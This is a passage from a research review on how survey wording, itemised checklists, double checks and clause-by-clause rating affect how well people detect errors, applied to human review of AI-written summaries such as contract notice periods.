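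Ratings of websites gave a similar result. In a study of 200 IBM employees rating car-insurance sites, half responded to agree/disagree statements and half answered specific questions. Average scores did not differ significantly on 12 of the 14 matched measures. On the other two, the agree/disagree scores were lower, the opposite of what acquiescence would produce. But average scores can't show whether one form recorded individual opinions more accurately.

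*Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions* (Wessman, 2023) reports an experiment in which members of an online panel in Sweden judged political proposals on one of three randomly assigned forms. One form asked how far they agreed with each proposal, another asked how good it was, and the third used item-specific questions. The first two groups also saw the reverse of two proposals on a separate screen, such as making the public sector larger instead of smaller. Of the roughly 2,900 people in those groups, only 14 gave the most favourable answer to both a proposal and its reverse. The item-specific answers correlated slightly better with some related measures, such as political orientation.

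The count of 14 is strict because it leaves out anyone who mildly agreed with both a proposal and its opposite. The Swedish "agree" scale also differed from a normal agree/disagree scale, because four of its five options were degrees of agreement, from "agree a little" to "agree completely". The panel members had volunteered for surveys, and 59% of those invited completed this one, so the respondents may have been unusually willing to read carefully.

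For *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (2019), Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues randomly gave 64 people in Wisconsin either an item-specific or an agree/disagree version of an 11-item scale and questioned them about their thinking as they answered. The item-specific version was less reliable, though the researchers had expected it to be more so. Its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely answers to a scale's items correlate, was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the agree/disagree version. Neither version was better at predicting whether people would take part in medical research. People gave no usable answer to 10% of the item-specific questions, compared with 3% of the agree/disagree questions.

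Yet people seemed to think harder about the item-specific questions. The first agree/disagree item took longer to answer than its item-specific counterpart, but the item-specific questions took longer over the whole scale. They also led to more hesitant answers and more answers that fit none of the options. This was partly because people had to remember a changing set of options, which interviewers read aloud without showing them on a card. A review screen would avoid that problem by displaying the options.

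### Why the results differ

These experiments used different measures. Cronbach's alpha is high whenever people answer a scale's items alike, whether because of their opinions or out of habit. The 2019 paper describes an experiment by Kuru and Pasek on Facebook use in which removing the effect of habit lowered the apparent reliability of agree/disagree items but not of item-specific ones. Saris and colleagues designed their method to separate opinion from habit, which is one reason to give their results more weight. But blanket agreement can't fully explain the Wisconsin result. About half of the scale's items expressed trust and half distrust, so a person who agreed with everything would have made the scale look less consistent. The changing answer options may also have added some noise.

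The two forms also tend to differ in more than wording. Agree/disagree scales usually run between two opposites, whereas item-specific scales often run from "not at all" upwards. Ipsos (2022), a polling company, points out that this difference has confounded earlier comparisons, including Kuru and Pasek's. In the Swedish experiment, the item-specific questions appeared one to a screen and the agree/disagree questions appeared in a grid, so the layout might explain any difference in the answers.

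Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues found 20 experiments that directly compared item-specific questions with agree/disagree questions. Of the nine that reported on validity, three favoured item-specific questions, none favoured agree/disagree questions and six found no consistent difference. On reliability, five favoured item-specific questions, two favoured agree/disagree questions and two found no difference. Four of the eight that looked for acquiescence found more of it in agree/disagree questions. They recommend item-specific questions for most purposes. That seems reasonable because there are few exceptions, but the gain is much less dependable than the European figures alone suggest.

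Some of the benefit of specific questions may come from their varied answer options. Höhne (2018), in *Question Format, Response Effort, and Response Quality*, argues that an unchanging agree/disagree scale bores people and encourages shallow reading, while answer options that change from question to question keep their attention. This fits eye-tracking studies that Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues describe, in which people spent about the same effort on the questions in both forms but looked longer at item-specific answer options. When both forms appeared in grids with constant options, response times did not differ. An approval screen has the same two buttons every time, so on Höhne's account it should also encourage shallow reading, as habituation does with permission prompts. A screen that asked the same specific question about every contract might eventually have the same effect.

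### Questions about facts

Surveys about political misinformation are closer to a contract reviewer's task because both deal with facts. These surveys often present a claim and ask whether it is true. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, suspected that some people who seemed to believe false claims were only agreeing with the question.

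Researchers ran six surveys in the United States and China with 53 questions, each in two opposite versions. One respondent might see "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and another "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". Without acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, the share who accept the first should equal the share who reject the second. For 52 of the 53 questions, a larger share expressed belief in the original claim when doing so meant answering "true" or "agree". The gap was often small, but it was large for the claim that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails in October 2016. When the question stated the claim, 64% endorsed it. When the question stated the opposite, only 22% endorsed the original claim by rejecting the statement.

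Hill and Roberts also offer a correction. If acquiescence adds *δ* to measured belief under one wording and subtracts *δ* under the other, the average of the two results is the true level of belief, and half the gap between them is *δ*. For the FBI question, this gives 43% belief and a bias of 21 percentage points. The method works only if acquiescence is equally strong under both wordings, which the researchers did not test.

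To check whether the bias arose because "did not" changes the meaning or confuses people, Hill and Roberts looked separately at 35 questions whose two versions were clear logical opposites. The bias there was, if anything, slightly larger. Paying people for correct answers did not remove it. Gaps were generally larger in China, where many questions concerned American conspiracy theories that respondents may never have heard of. This fits the idea that people agree when they don't know the answer.

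The same amount of acquiescence distorts survey results more when few people hold a belief. Suppose 2% of people believe a strange rumour and a tenth of the rest say "true" to anything they don't recognise. The survey will show nearly 12% believers, but about five in six of them won't actually believe the rumour.

### A correction and two replications

Hill and Roberts originally reported that less educated people acquiesced more, consistent with decades of earlier research. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) reports that a coding error produced this result. The survey company had recorded "none of the above" for education as −3105, and the analysis treated this number as a real level of schooling. Only 14 of 2,055 respondents had that code, but removing them reversed the finding, and people with postgraduate degrees now appeared to acquiesce the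 most. Hill and Roberts published a correction and called for further study.

Cruz and colleagues considered several explanations. Educated people might half-remember the events and defer to the researchers on details, or they might be less willing to choose "not sure". Some of the people who reported postgraduate degrees might also have been careless or dishonest respondents who didn't have one. To find out, the team repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people on the original platform, Lucid (now part of Cint), and 3,036 on Bovitz, a panel with a better record for response quality.

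| Survey | Gap between the two wordings | Larger gap among the more educated? |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Lucid, 2020 | 14.7 points | Yes, after the correction |
| Replication, Lucid/Cint, 2025 | 11.7 points | Yes |
| Replication, Bovitz, 2025 | 4.9 points | No |

One new question was about a rumour from the 2024 election campaign that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. It stated that the city manager had either "confirmed" or "denied" credible reports of this. On Lucid/Cint, the wording changed the answers of self-described postgraduates by nearly 25 points. On Bovitz, it made no significant difference at any level of education.

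The education result is best explained by respondents who were not reading and had also given false details about themselves. They distort the figures most in small groups, such as postgraduates, because those groups have few genuine members. Among Lucid/Cint respondents who passed every attention check, the link with education was weaker but still present.

Acquiescence still appeared in the replications, with a statistically significant gap of about five points in the better panel. That was less than half the gap in the other panel, so the size of the bias seems to depend heavily on who is answering and how carefully. The panels may also differ in other ways, since people were not randomly assigned to them.

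### From surveys to reviewing AI outputs

The experiments on attitudes moderately support the claim that specific questions give more consistent data, though the Wisconsin study suggests that this doesn't always hold. They provide almost no evidence about catching errors, because the questions had no right answers.

The questions in the misinformation surveys have right answers, but people answered them from memory, often about events several years old. A contract reviewer can read the relevant clause before answering. A reviewer who doesn't is in much the same position as a respondent who has never heard of the rumour in the question, and that is when a tendency to agree should matter most.

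The question "Is the notice period 30 days?" encourages a "yes" much as these survey items encourage a "true", so reviewers need a stronger reason to object. But if careful reviewers showed only the five-point gap found on Bovitz, most of the poor performance of Anthropic's testers would have to come from something other than acquiescence, such as not reading the command. Acquiescence may be a larger concern for organisations that buy judgments of AI outputs from online panels resembling Lucid's.

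Survey researchers' usual remedy, mixing opposite wordings, is less useful in review because it corrects an average across many people without identifying which individual answers were wrong. That is enough for a pollster, but a manager who relies on one mistaken "yes" about one contract will still send the notice too late.

Negative wordings also cause mistakes. In an experiment by Eifermann, which Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer recount, people judged simple statements about numbers. They made errors on 2% of the affirmative statements and 35% of those containing "not", such as "6 is not an even number". A reviewer asked to confirm that clause 9 does not give 30 days might easily click the wrong button even after reading the clause correctly. Asking about a different figure would make "no" the right answer without adding a negative.

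Cruz and colleagues prefer questions that present both versions of a claim and ask which is more likely to be true. The equivalent for a contract would be "Does clause 9 give 30 days or 60?", where neither answer amounts to agreeing. But the screen would need a believable alternative for every summary, including the correct ones, because if only incorrect summaries had a second figure, it would reveal the error.

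In a survey, an item-specific question also has the advantage of not suggesting an answer. Someone with no opinion on how often doctors discuss treatment may pick an option at random. The question usually loses this advantage in review, because the AI's summary gives the reviewer a suggested answer.

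## Do itemised checklists catch more errors than a general instruction to check?

Hospital studies provide some of the best evidence about how well people check work against a source, because researchers have planted errors in simulated treatments and counted how many the staff caught.

Researchers at a Toronto hospital compared two checklists for portable pumps that deliver chemotherapy. One nurse programs the pump, and a second uses a checklist to verify the settings, the drug label and the doctor's order. Ten nurses each checked 14 pumps in a mock ward while actors playing patients interrupted them. They used the unit's existing checklist for half of the pumps and a revised one for the rest.

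| Planted error | Existing checklist | Caught | Revised checklist | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug is for another patient | Instruction at the top of the form to compare the label with the patient's armband | 3 of 20 | The same comparison as an item in the list | 16 of 20 |
| Label does not match the order | Item to check the label against the order, naming no details | 9 of 20 | Unchanged | 12 of 20 |
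| Order is wrong for this patient | Nothing | None | General reminder to stop and ask whether the order makes sense | None |

Both lists also had a separate item for each pump setting, and nurses caught between 80% and 90% of wrong settings with either one.

The wrong-patient result is the most informative because the researchers changed the checklist while keeping the type of error the same. The old form already told nurses to look at the armband, but the researchers saw on the real ward that nurses did not routinely do it. Moving the instruction into the list of steps that nurses worked through one by one raised the catch rate from 15% to 80%.

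Comparing the rows suggests that more specific instructions work better, but the errors also differ in difficulty. A nurse can find a wrong armband just by comparing two names, but has to know the treatment protocols and the patient's condition to see that an order is wrong for that patient. The general reminder failed, but the experiment can't show whether a specific question, such as one about the dose for the patient's weight, would have worked.

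Pfeiffer (2020) uses "check" to mean comparing information from two sources, and treats critical thinking about a prescription as a different activity. Comparing a contract summary with clause 9 is a check in this sense.

Ten nurses is a very small sample, and the researchers did not report how often the nurses objected to correctly set pumps. A checklist item about the patient's identity probably causes few false alarms, since names and record numbers either match or don't.

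### Checklists for diagnosis

Research on medical diagnosis has compared specific and general prompts more often. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, divides diagnostic checklists into two kinds. Content-specific checklists contain features to examine or diseases to consider. Process-focused checklists are meant to make doctors think more carefully, with questions such as "What else can it be?"

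Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, asked 16 trainee heart specialists to interpret 12 difficult electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. After each one, the trainees checked their own interpretation. For half of the ECGs, they saw only a general on-screen instruction to check it. For the other half, the instruction was to check it by identifying six features: rate, rhythm, axis, hypertrophy, ischemia and intervals.

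The trainees removed an average of 0.27 errors per ECG with the six-item list and 0.04 with the general instruction. They had started with about 1.5 errors per ECG, so they fixed less than a fifth of their mistakes even with the list. Eye tracking showed that they looked at more of the recording when they had the list, and for longer (32 seconds compared with 21). The researchers acknowledge that the extra time could explain the whole benefit. If so, a screen that only slowed people down might work as well, though the ten-second wait in the permission experiment did not improve sensitivity.

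Sibbald and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which doctors examined a simulated patient's heart and then reviewed their diagnosis with a checklist. The checklist helped only when they could examine the patient again, not when they went through the items from memory. Similarly, asking a reviewer about a contract's notice period would probably help little if they no longer have the contract open.

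Other studies of ECGs have found no benefit. In another comparison by Sibbald's group, described by AHRQ, neither the content-specific list nor a process-focused one significantly improved interpretation. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* (Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues, 2026), 31 paediatricians in Spain's Balearic Islands read ten children's ECGs, five of which showed signs of a risk of sudden death. Some of the paediatricians, chosen at random, had a checklist of ten findings.

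Those with the checklist caught 73% of the dangerous ECGs and wrongly flagged 17% of the others, compared with 79% and 20% for those without it. These rates give a signal-detection d′ of about 1.57 with the checklist and 1.65 without it, so there is no sign that the checklist helped. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist can't make up for missing expertise. A doctor who can't recognise a delta wave, a sign of one of the conditions, gets little help from an item that mentions it. The form may also have contributed, because it has only one box for each finding, so an empty box could mean that the finding was absent or that nobody looked. A tick is also a good sign for the first item but a bad sign for nine others.

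AHRQ describes an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues in which 188 medical students in Japan diagnosed five written cases, first quickly and then again with each of two kinds of checklist. One was a general checklist, with items such as whether they had taken a complete medical history. The other listed diseases that could explain the symptoms. The order of the checklists depended on the student's university.

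| Order of checklists | First answer correct | Correct after first checklist | Correct after second checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, then diseases | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| Diseases, then general | 53% | 59% | 60% |

The disease list made more difference in both groups. But each new list also gave students another five minutes with the cases, and no group reconsidered its answers without a list. The improvement came from the three harder cases. In the two easy ones, students did slightly worse with the disease list, perhaps because it gave them reasons to abandon a correct answer.

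Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, ran a better-controlled version. They randomly assigned 90 medical students in Berlin to different instructions for diagnosing six simulated patients who were short of breath. A control group gave only a final diagnosis. Another group wrote down and ranked every diagnosis they considered. A third did the same with a list of 17 diseases, which included the right one for only half of the cases. The students knew it might be missing.

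| Instructions | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis only | 49% | 59 |
| Write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 |
| The same, with a list that includes the right disease | 75% | 73 |
| The same, with a list that omits it | 43% | 68 |

The general prompt to consider alternatives made no clear difference. The list helped a great deal when it included the answer. When it didn't, accuracy was slightly lower than in the control group, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Even without the answer on the list, the students were more confident than the control group. An organisation that adds a checklist to its review screen should therefore not treat reviewers' greater confidence as evidence that it works.

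A list that includes the right disease also partly gives away the answer, whereas a question like "What notice period does clause 9 give?" only shows the reviewer where to look. The 75% figure therefore probably overstates what specific questions would achieve in document review.

A checklist can also make people more reluctant to flag a problem. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists who used checklists for mental disorders were more confident and made fewer false diagnoses than those who relied on their own judgment, but they could also miss more real disorders. They seem to have set a higher threshold for diagnosis, which makes sense if they held back until the patient met every criterion on the list.

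The average benefit seems small. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022) combined 26 studies in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* and estimated that these tools can slightly improve diagnostic accuracy. Content-specific checklists look more promising than general ones, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) considers the evidence thin.

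### Reminders and required answers in peer review

Medical journals ask other researchers to review the manuscript of a clinical trial before publishing it. Reviewers are supposed to notice if the manuscript leaves out important details, such as how the trial team assigned patients to treatments. The CONSORT guideline lists what a report of a randomised trial should include.

Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested the simplest way to use such a list. The journal emailed reviewers of a random half of the manuscripts the ten most important and poorly reported CONSORT items, with a short description of each. It asked them to check that the manuscript covered the items and to request anything missing. A second experiment did the same for trial protocols, the plans researchers publish in advance, using the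 equivalent guideline.

The emails made almost no difference. Among 243 published trial reports, the articles adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. For 178 protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. These were well-run randomised experiments, but they measured reporting in the published articles rather than what the reviewers noticed. Some reviewers may have asked for missing details that the authors never added.

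Naming specific items in the reminders was evidently not enough on its own. But nobody asked reviewers to return an answer for each item, so they could read or ignore the email and write the same report as before.

COBPeer, an online tool, divides eight parts of the CONSORT guideline into short points and requires the user to answer whether the manuscript fully reports each one. For a ninth check, the user compares the trial's main outcome in the manuscript with the one in a public register, because researchers sometimes change the outcome after seeing the data. The software then writes a report listing what is missing, so the user doesn't have to decide whether a gap is worth raising.

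Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, gave the tool to 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial report. Each took a training module and assessed one manuscript. The study compared their answers with the comments of the journals' original reviewers on the same manuscripts, using the judgment of experienced researchers as the answer key. The table gives the published rates and the values of d′ and c that follow from them. (Medical papers call the catch rate "sensitivity", which is not the same thing as d′.)

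| Fault and reviewers | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: usual reviewers | 20% | 23% | −0.10 | 0.79 |
| Incomplete reporting: COBPeer users | 86% | 39% | 1.36 | −0.40 |
| Changed main outcome: usual reviewers | 11% | 2% | 0.83 | 1.64 |
| Changed main outcome: COBPeer users | 61% | 23% | 1.02 | 0.23 |

For incomplete reporting, the improvement is too large to come only from a lower threshold for complaining. The usual reviewers were no more likely to complain about incomplete parts of a manuscript than about adequate ones. COBPeer users could tell the two apart reasonably well, although they also complained about 39% of the adequate parts. For changed outcomes, the catch rate rose more than fivefold but d′ hardly changed, so most of that gain may come from reviewers being readier to object. These d′ values are rough because few outcomes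 had been changed.

COBPeer's scoring rule also produces false rejections. It marks a whole part as incomplete if a single point is missing, whereas the experts did so only if the gap would seriously hinder someone using the trial in a later evidence review.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the usual reviewers. They had to judge the whole study, and the researchers counted a miss even when a reviewer noticed a missing detail but didn't mention it because it seemed unimportant. COBPeer users were trained and only had to check the reporting. The difference between COBPeer and the emailed reminders fits the idea that requiring answers matters, but the training and the narrower task could explain much of it.

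Journals also tend to make authors submit a completed checklist with their manuscript. According to *Enhancing reporting through structure*, this has had little effect because editors and reviewers often overlook the forms. The same paper cites a randomised trial as showing that involving an expert in the guideline helps. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of this kind, in which a researcher who knew CONSORT well evaluated 12 of 24 manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open*.

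### Software inspection

Programmers have used checklists to review one another's work for decades, and experiments on these reviews show that a list of questions can fail even when reviewers have plenty of time. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students look for known faults in documents describing what a program should do. Some read without guidance, some used a checklist covering many kinds of fault, and some followed a "scenario", a procedure with questions aimed at one kind of fault.

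The students with checklists found no more faults than those without guidance, but the students with scenarios did. They did better on the faults that their scenario targeted, and no worse on others. Students with scenarios had to work through the document to answer the questions, whereas those with checklists could just keep the list in mind while reading. But scenarios also divided the work, with different team members looking for different faults, which may explain some of the advantage. Other groups have repeated the experiment, with mixed results.

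In a more recent experiment, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a code change that contained a security vulnerability. Telling them to look for security problems made them about eight times as likely to find it. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the vulnerability.

"Look for security problems" is much more specific than "does this make sense?", which may explain the apparent conflict with the chemotherapy result. The security instruction names a type of error that developers would otherwise not have been thinking about, and those who could recognise the vulnerability may have needed no further help. The equivalent for a contract summary would be "check the notice period against the contract", which might achieve most of what a longer list of questions could.

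### Independent double checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines. In an independent double check, each nurse verifies the drug, dose and other details separately. In a "primed" check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by saying "This is 5 milligrams of morphine, can you check it?" The second nurse may then see what the first described, even if it is wrong.

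*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Pairs of nurses prepared medicines containing planted errors, sometimes with an independent double check and sometimes with one nurse checking alone.

| Nurses | Caught by a single check | Caught by an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
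| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Two nurses together caught 77.7% of errors. If each had a 66.3% chance of catching any given error, independently of the other, they would have caught about 89%. Some errors are probably hard for everyone, so both nurses would tend to miss them. The researchers also found "social loafing", where people try less hard because someone else shares the task. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

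The double check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The trial compared two people with one, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the second check being independent.

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) reports an earlier simulation with two planted errors, a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight. Pairs using a double check caught more errors, but only 7 of 21 pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 2 of 22 in the single-check group. *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, an article in the patient safety trade publication PSQH, points out that the wrong vial was the more straightforward error. As with the chemotherapy pumps, people were better at noticing a mismatch than at judging whether an order was right.

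In practice, checks are rarely independent. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nurses give 3,563 doses for which hospital policy required an independent double check. The nurses did one for only 36 doses, or 1%, and did a primed check, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for 92.5%. Error rates were nearly the same with and without a completed double check, at 72 and 71 per 100 doses. Relatively few doses had no completed check, and nurses may have skipped checks in easier cases, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, likewise found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors.

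When the policy let nurses choose whether to double-check a dose, the doses they double-checked had fewer errors (29 per 100) than those they didn't (37 per 100). The observers found that less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for these optional checks. A nurse who asks for help because they are unsure probably gets a more careful check than one who needs a second signature.

The designers of the revised chemotherapy checklist also tried to make the second nurse's check more independent. They listed the items in the sequence of the pump's screens, so that the nurse could copy down the settings before looking at the medication order. This did not increase the share of wrong settings that nurses caught. The researchers concluded that they had only moved the problem to a later step. The nurse now read the pump without knowing what to expect, but still had to compare the completed list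 with the medication order, and could see a match where there was none. Software could make that last comparison, as with the pairing codes for wireless devices.

### Ticking without checking

The best-known medical checklist is the World Health Organization's list for surgery. It has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments, which staff go through at three points in an operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared results at eight hospitals around the world before and after they introduced the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and serious complications fell from 11% to 7%.

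Ontario later had its hospitals adopt surgical checklists and publish how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before adoption with a similar number afterwards. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

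The results may differ for several reasons. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed to their results, and staff in the eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching them. Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape thought the most likely explanation was that staff had not really used the checklist, despite what the hospitals reported. Neither study counted the errors that staff caught, and the checklist may also work in other ways, such as by making team members introduce themselves. The two studies are therefore weak evidence on whether itemised questions improve error detection.

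Research on medication checks fits Leape's explanation. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, warns that a record of a completed double check does not mean that the nurses worked independently or paid attention. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which staff prepared and gave an opioid, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, the step they performed most often. If these participants had ticked a box for "double check completed", many of the ticks would have been false.

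Airlines use "challenge and response" checklists, which make it harder to confirm an item without checking it. One pilot reads out an item, such as "flaps", the wing surfaces that provide extra lift at low speed. The other pilot looks at the control or instrument and answers aloud. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a report for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1990) recommended that the answer should give the item's status or value, such as "fifteen" for the flap angle, rather than just "checked" or "set". Unlike someone ticking a paper form alone, the pilot who answers has a listener who can hear whether an answer is missing or wrong, and who may be able to see the same instrument.

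People can say a specific value out of habit, without checking it. In August 1988, the crew of Delta Air Lines flight 1141 tried to take off from Dallas–Fort Worth without extending the flaps, and 14 people died in the crash. The cockpit recorder captured the flight engineer calling "flaps" and the first officer answering "fifteen, fifteen, green light". This was the right answer for a normal take-off, and a pilot who had given it hundreds of times could say it without looking. Similarly, if nearly every contract gave 30 days' notice, a reviewer asked for the notice period could answer "30 days" without reading the contract.

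### Which features help

Naming the error to look for has the most direct support. It helped nurses find wrong-patient errors and, in some experiments, helped doctors correct their diagnoses, while general reminders to think harder helped little or not at all. The exceptions suggest that it works mainly when people already know how to recognise the error and have the source in front of them. The Spanish paediatricians may have lacked the skill, and the doctors who reviewed their diagnosis from memory lacked the source. A contract reviewer with clause 9 on the screen has both the skill and the source.

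The case for requiring a result is more indirect. COBPeer and aviation checklists both require one, and the emailed reminders that failed did not, but none of these studies compared a tick with a reported value with everything else kept the same. Sibbald's trainees also benefited from going through the six features silently, and only had to say whether they had changed their interpretation. A required answer may matter more for people who would otherwise skip the check than for laboratory volunteers whose eye movements are being tracked. An organisation could fairly easily test the effect of requiring an answer by randomly giving some reviewers a tick box for "I have checked the notice period" and others an empty box for the number of days.

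An independent check by a second person helped experienced nurses but took considerably more time, and the benefit may have come from having a second person rather than from the independence. Reviews of AI outputs are usually closer to the primed check.

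## Do raters of AI outputs agree more when a judgment is split into parts?

Developers often pay people to rate AI-written text, either to compare systems or to produce training data (covered in the next section). Like reviewers, these raters can give the whole text one mark or judge it piece by piece. Researchers have measured agreement between raters much more often than the number of errors raters find, so most of the evidence here is about agreement.

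### Two ways to score a summary

Suppose three raters check whether a contract supports everything in an AI system's summary of it. For a whole-text rating, each rater reads both documents and gives the summary a single score, such as 80 out of 100. Each rater decides how many points to deduct for a wrong notice period, so two raters who noticed the same error might give 60 and 90.

For a clause-by-clause rating, someone first cuts the summary into short statements, usually at punctuation marks and conjunctions. The rater marks each statement 1 if the contract supports it and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average:

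score = (number of supported clauses) / (number of clauses)

If a summary has 20 clauses and only the notice period is wrong, it scores 95%. The raters no longer have to decide how serious the error is, because the formula gives every clause the same weight. For each clause, the rater sees the AI's claim and accepts or rejects it, which is like answering a yes/no question such as "Is the notice period 30 days?"

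### Long summaries

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. AI systems wrote most of the summaries, and people wrote the rest. Three raters scored each summary as a whole and three marked its clauses. The table shows the average standard deviation of the raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale.

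| Summaries | Whole-text rating | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical, with AI systems blocked from copying long phrases | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The spread in raters' judgments fell in every group, but only by about a fifth when the AI systems had to use their own words. Raters can quickly confirm a copied sentence, but they are more likely to disagree about a paraphrase.

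Both methods ranked the human writers and the two AI systems in the same order, but two unrelated rankings of three entries would match one time in six. The two methods were also used by different people. For the fiction, Krishna and colleagues reused whole-text ratings from an earlier project, and for the biomedical papers they hired new raters. Some of the difference in spread may therefore come from the raters.

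Marking every clause is slow, so the researchers also calculated what would happen if each rater marked a random half. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores, where 1 means an identical order, but the spread grew by 30% to 40%. Partial marking may be good enough for grading a system, but it is much less suitable for reviewing a single document, because if only one clause is wrong, a random half has a 50% chance of missing it. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial marking may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, though the systems they tested made many.

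Two other comparisons favour splitting but provide less evidence. In *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), two experts gave separate scores to the background, method, results and conclusion of AI-written abstracts. The combined scores had an interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of 0.26, compared with 0.40 for direct overall scores. Both methods again ranked the systems in the same order. But these ranges came from resampling the scores by computer, and the only direct scoring the paper describes was done by one annotator, so they provide little evidence about agreement between people. The paper's agreement figures are also puzzling, because Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance, is higher than the raw agreement for all four parts, which is impossible with the ordinary version of kappa.

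InFoBench, a 2024 benchmark by Qin and colleagues, breaks instructions to a chatbot into yes/no questions about whether the response meets each requirement. Qin and colleagues reported that this was more reliable than direct scoring. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025), three experts scored 250 responses directly from 1 to 5, and their scores correlated at 0.353 on the easy tasks and 0.519 on the hard ones. The correlation may have been lower on the easy tasks because most responses to them were good, and correlations tend to be low when there are few real differences for raters to agree on.

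### What averaging does to the spread

A smaller spread looks like better judgment, but averaging can produce it without any improvement in the individual judgments. If a rater makes *n* independent marks and each has a probability *p* of being "yes", the standard error of the average is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 20 marks with a 90% chance of "yes", this spread is √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or about 6.7 percentage points. Raters who never opened the source and marked a random 90% of clauses as supported would therefore show almost the same spread as the raters of the fiction summaries, which was 6.8 points. A single mark from such a random rater would have a spread of 30 points. Twenty clauses is realistic because Krishna and colleagues estimate that a typical 24-word summary has two or three clauses, and their fiction summaries averaged about 230 words.

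The results from marking half the clauses also fit this explanation. Halving the number of independent marks should increase the spread by a factor of √2, or about 41%, close to the 30% to 40% they found.

Their raters still agreed more often than guessing would produce. All three gave the same mark to 82% of the fiction clauses and 74% of the biomedical ones. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 for fiction and 0.53 for biomedical text. These figures compare marks one clause at a time, so averaging can't inflate them. They are better evidence of careful reading than the small spread, but the paper gives no comparable figure for the whole-text ratings.

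Averaging can also make whole-text ratings more stable. If raters' errors are independent, the average of seven whole-text ratings of a fiction summary would have a standard error of 18.5/√7, or about 7.0 points, which is nearly as stable as one rater's clause-by-clause score. A fair comparison would therefore give both methods the same total rater time.

Averaging does not remove errors that raters share. If all three raters of the contract summary don't read clause 9, they can agree perfectly on a score that is too high, and their agreement will fall if one of them reads it.

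Krishna and colleagues tested whether people who judge single clauses find errors. They changed 50 clauses, for example by swapping names or adding negations, and mixed them with 50 unchanged ones. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly. But nobody tested raters of whole summaries on the same errors, so this doesn't show that splitting the judgment helped.

The choice of raters made a large difference. On a similar qualifying task, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, got only 62% right, with a kappa of 0.15. Guessing would get about 50% right. Freelancers with professional writing experience got about 90% right, with a kappa of 0.71. Splitting the text into clauses was evidently not enough to make the Mechanical Turk workers reliable.

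### Working from a shared list of facts

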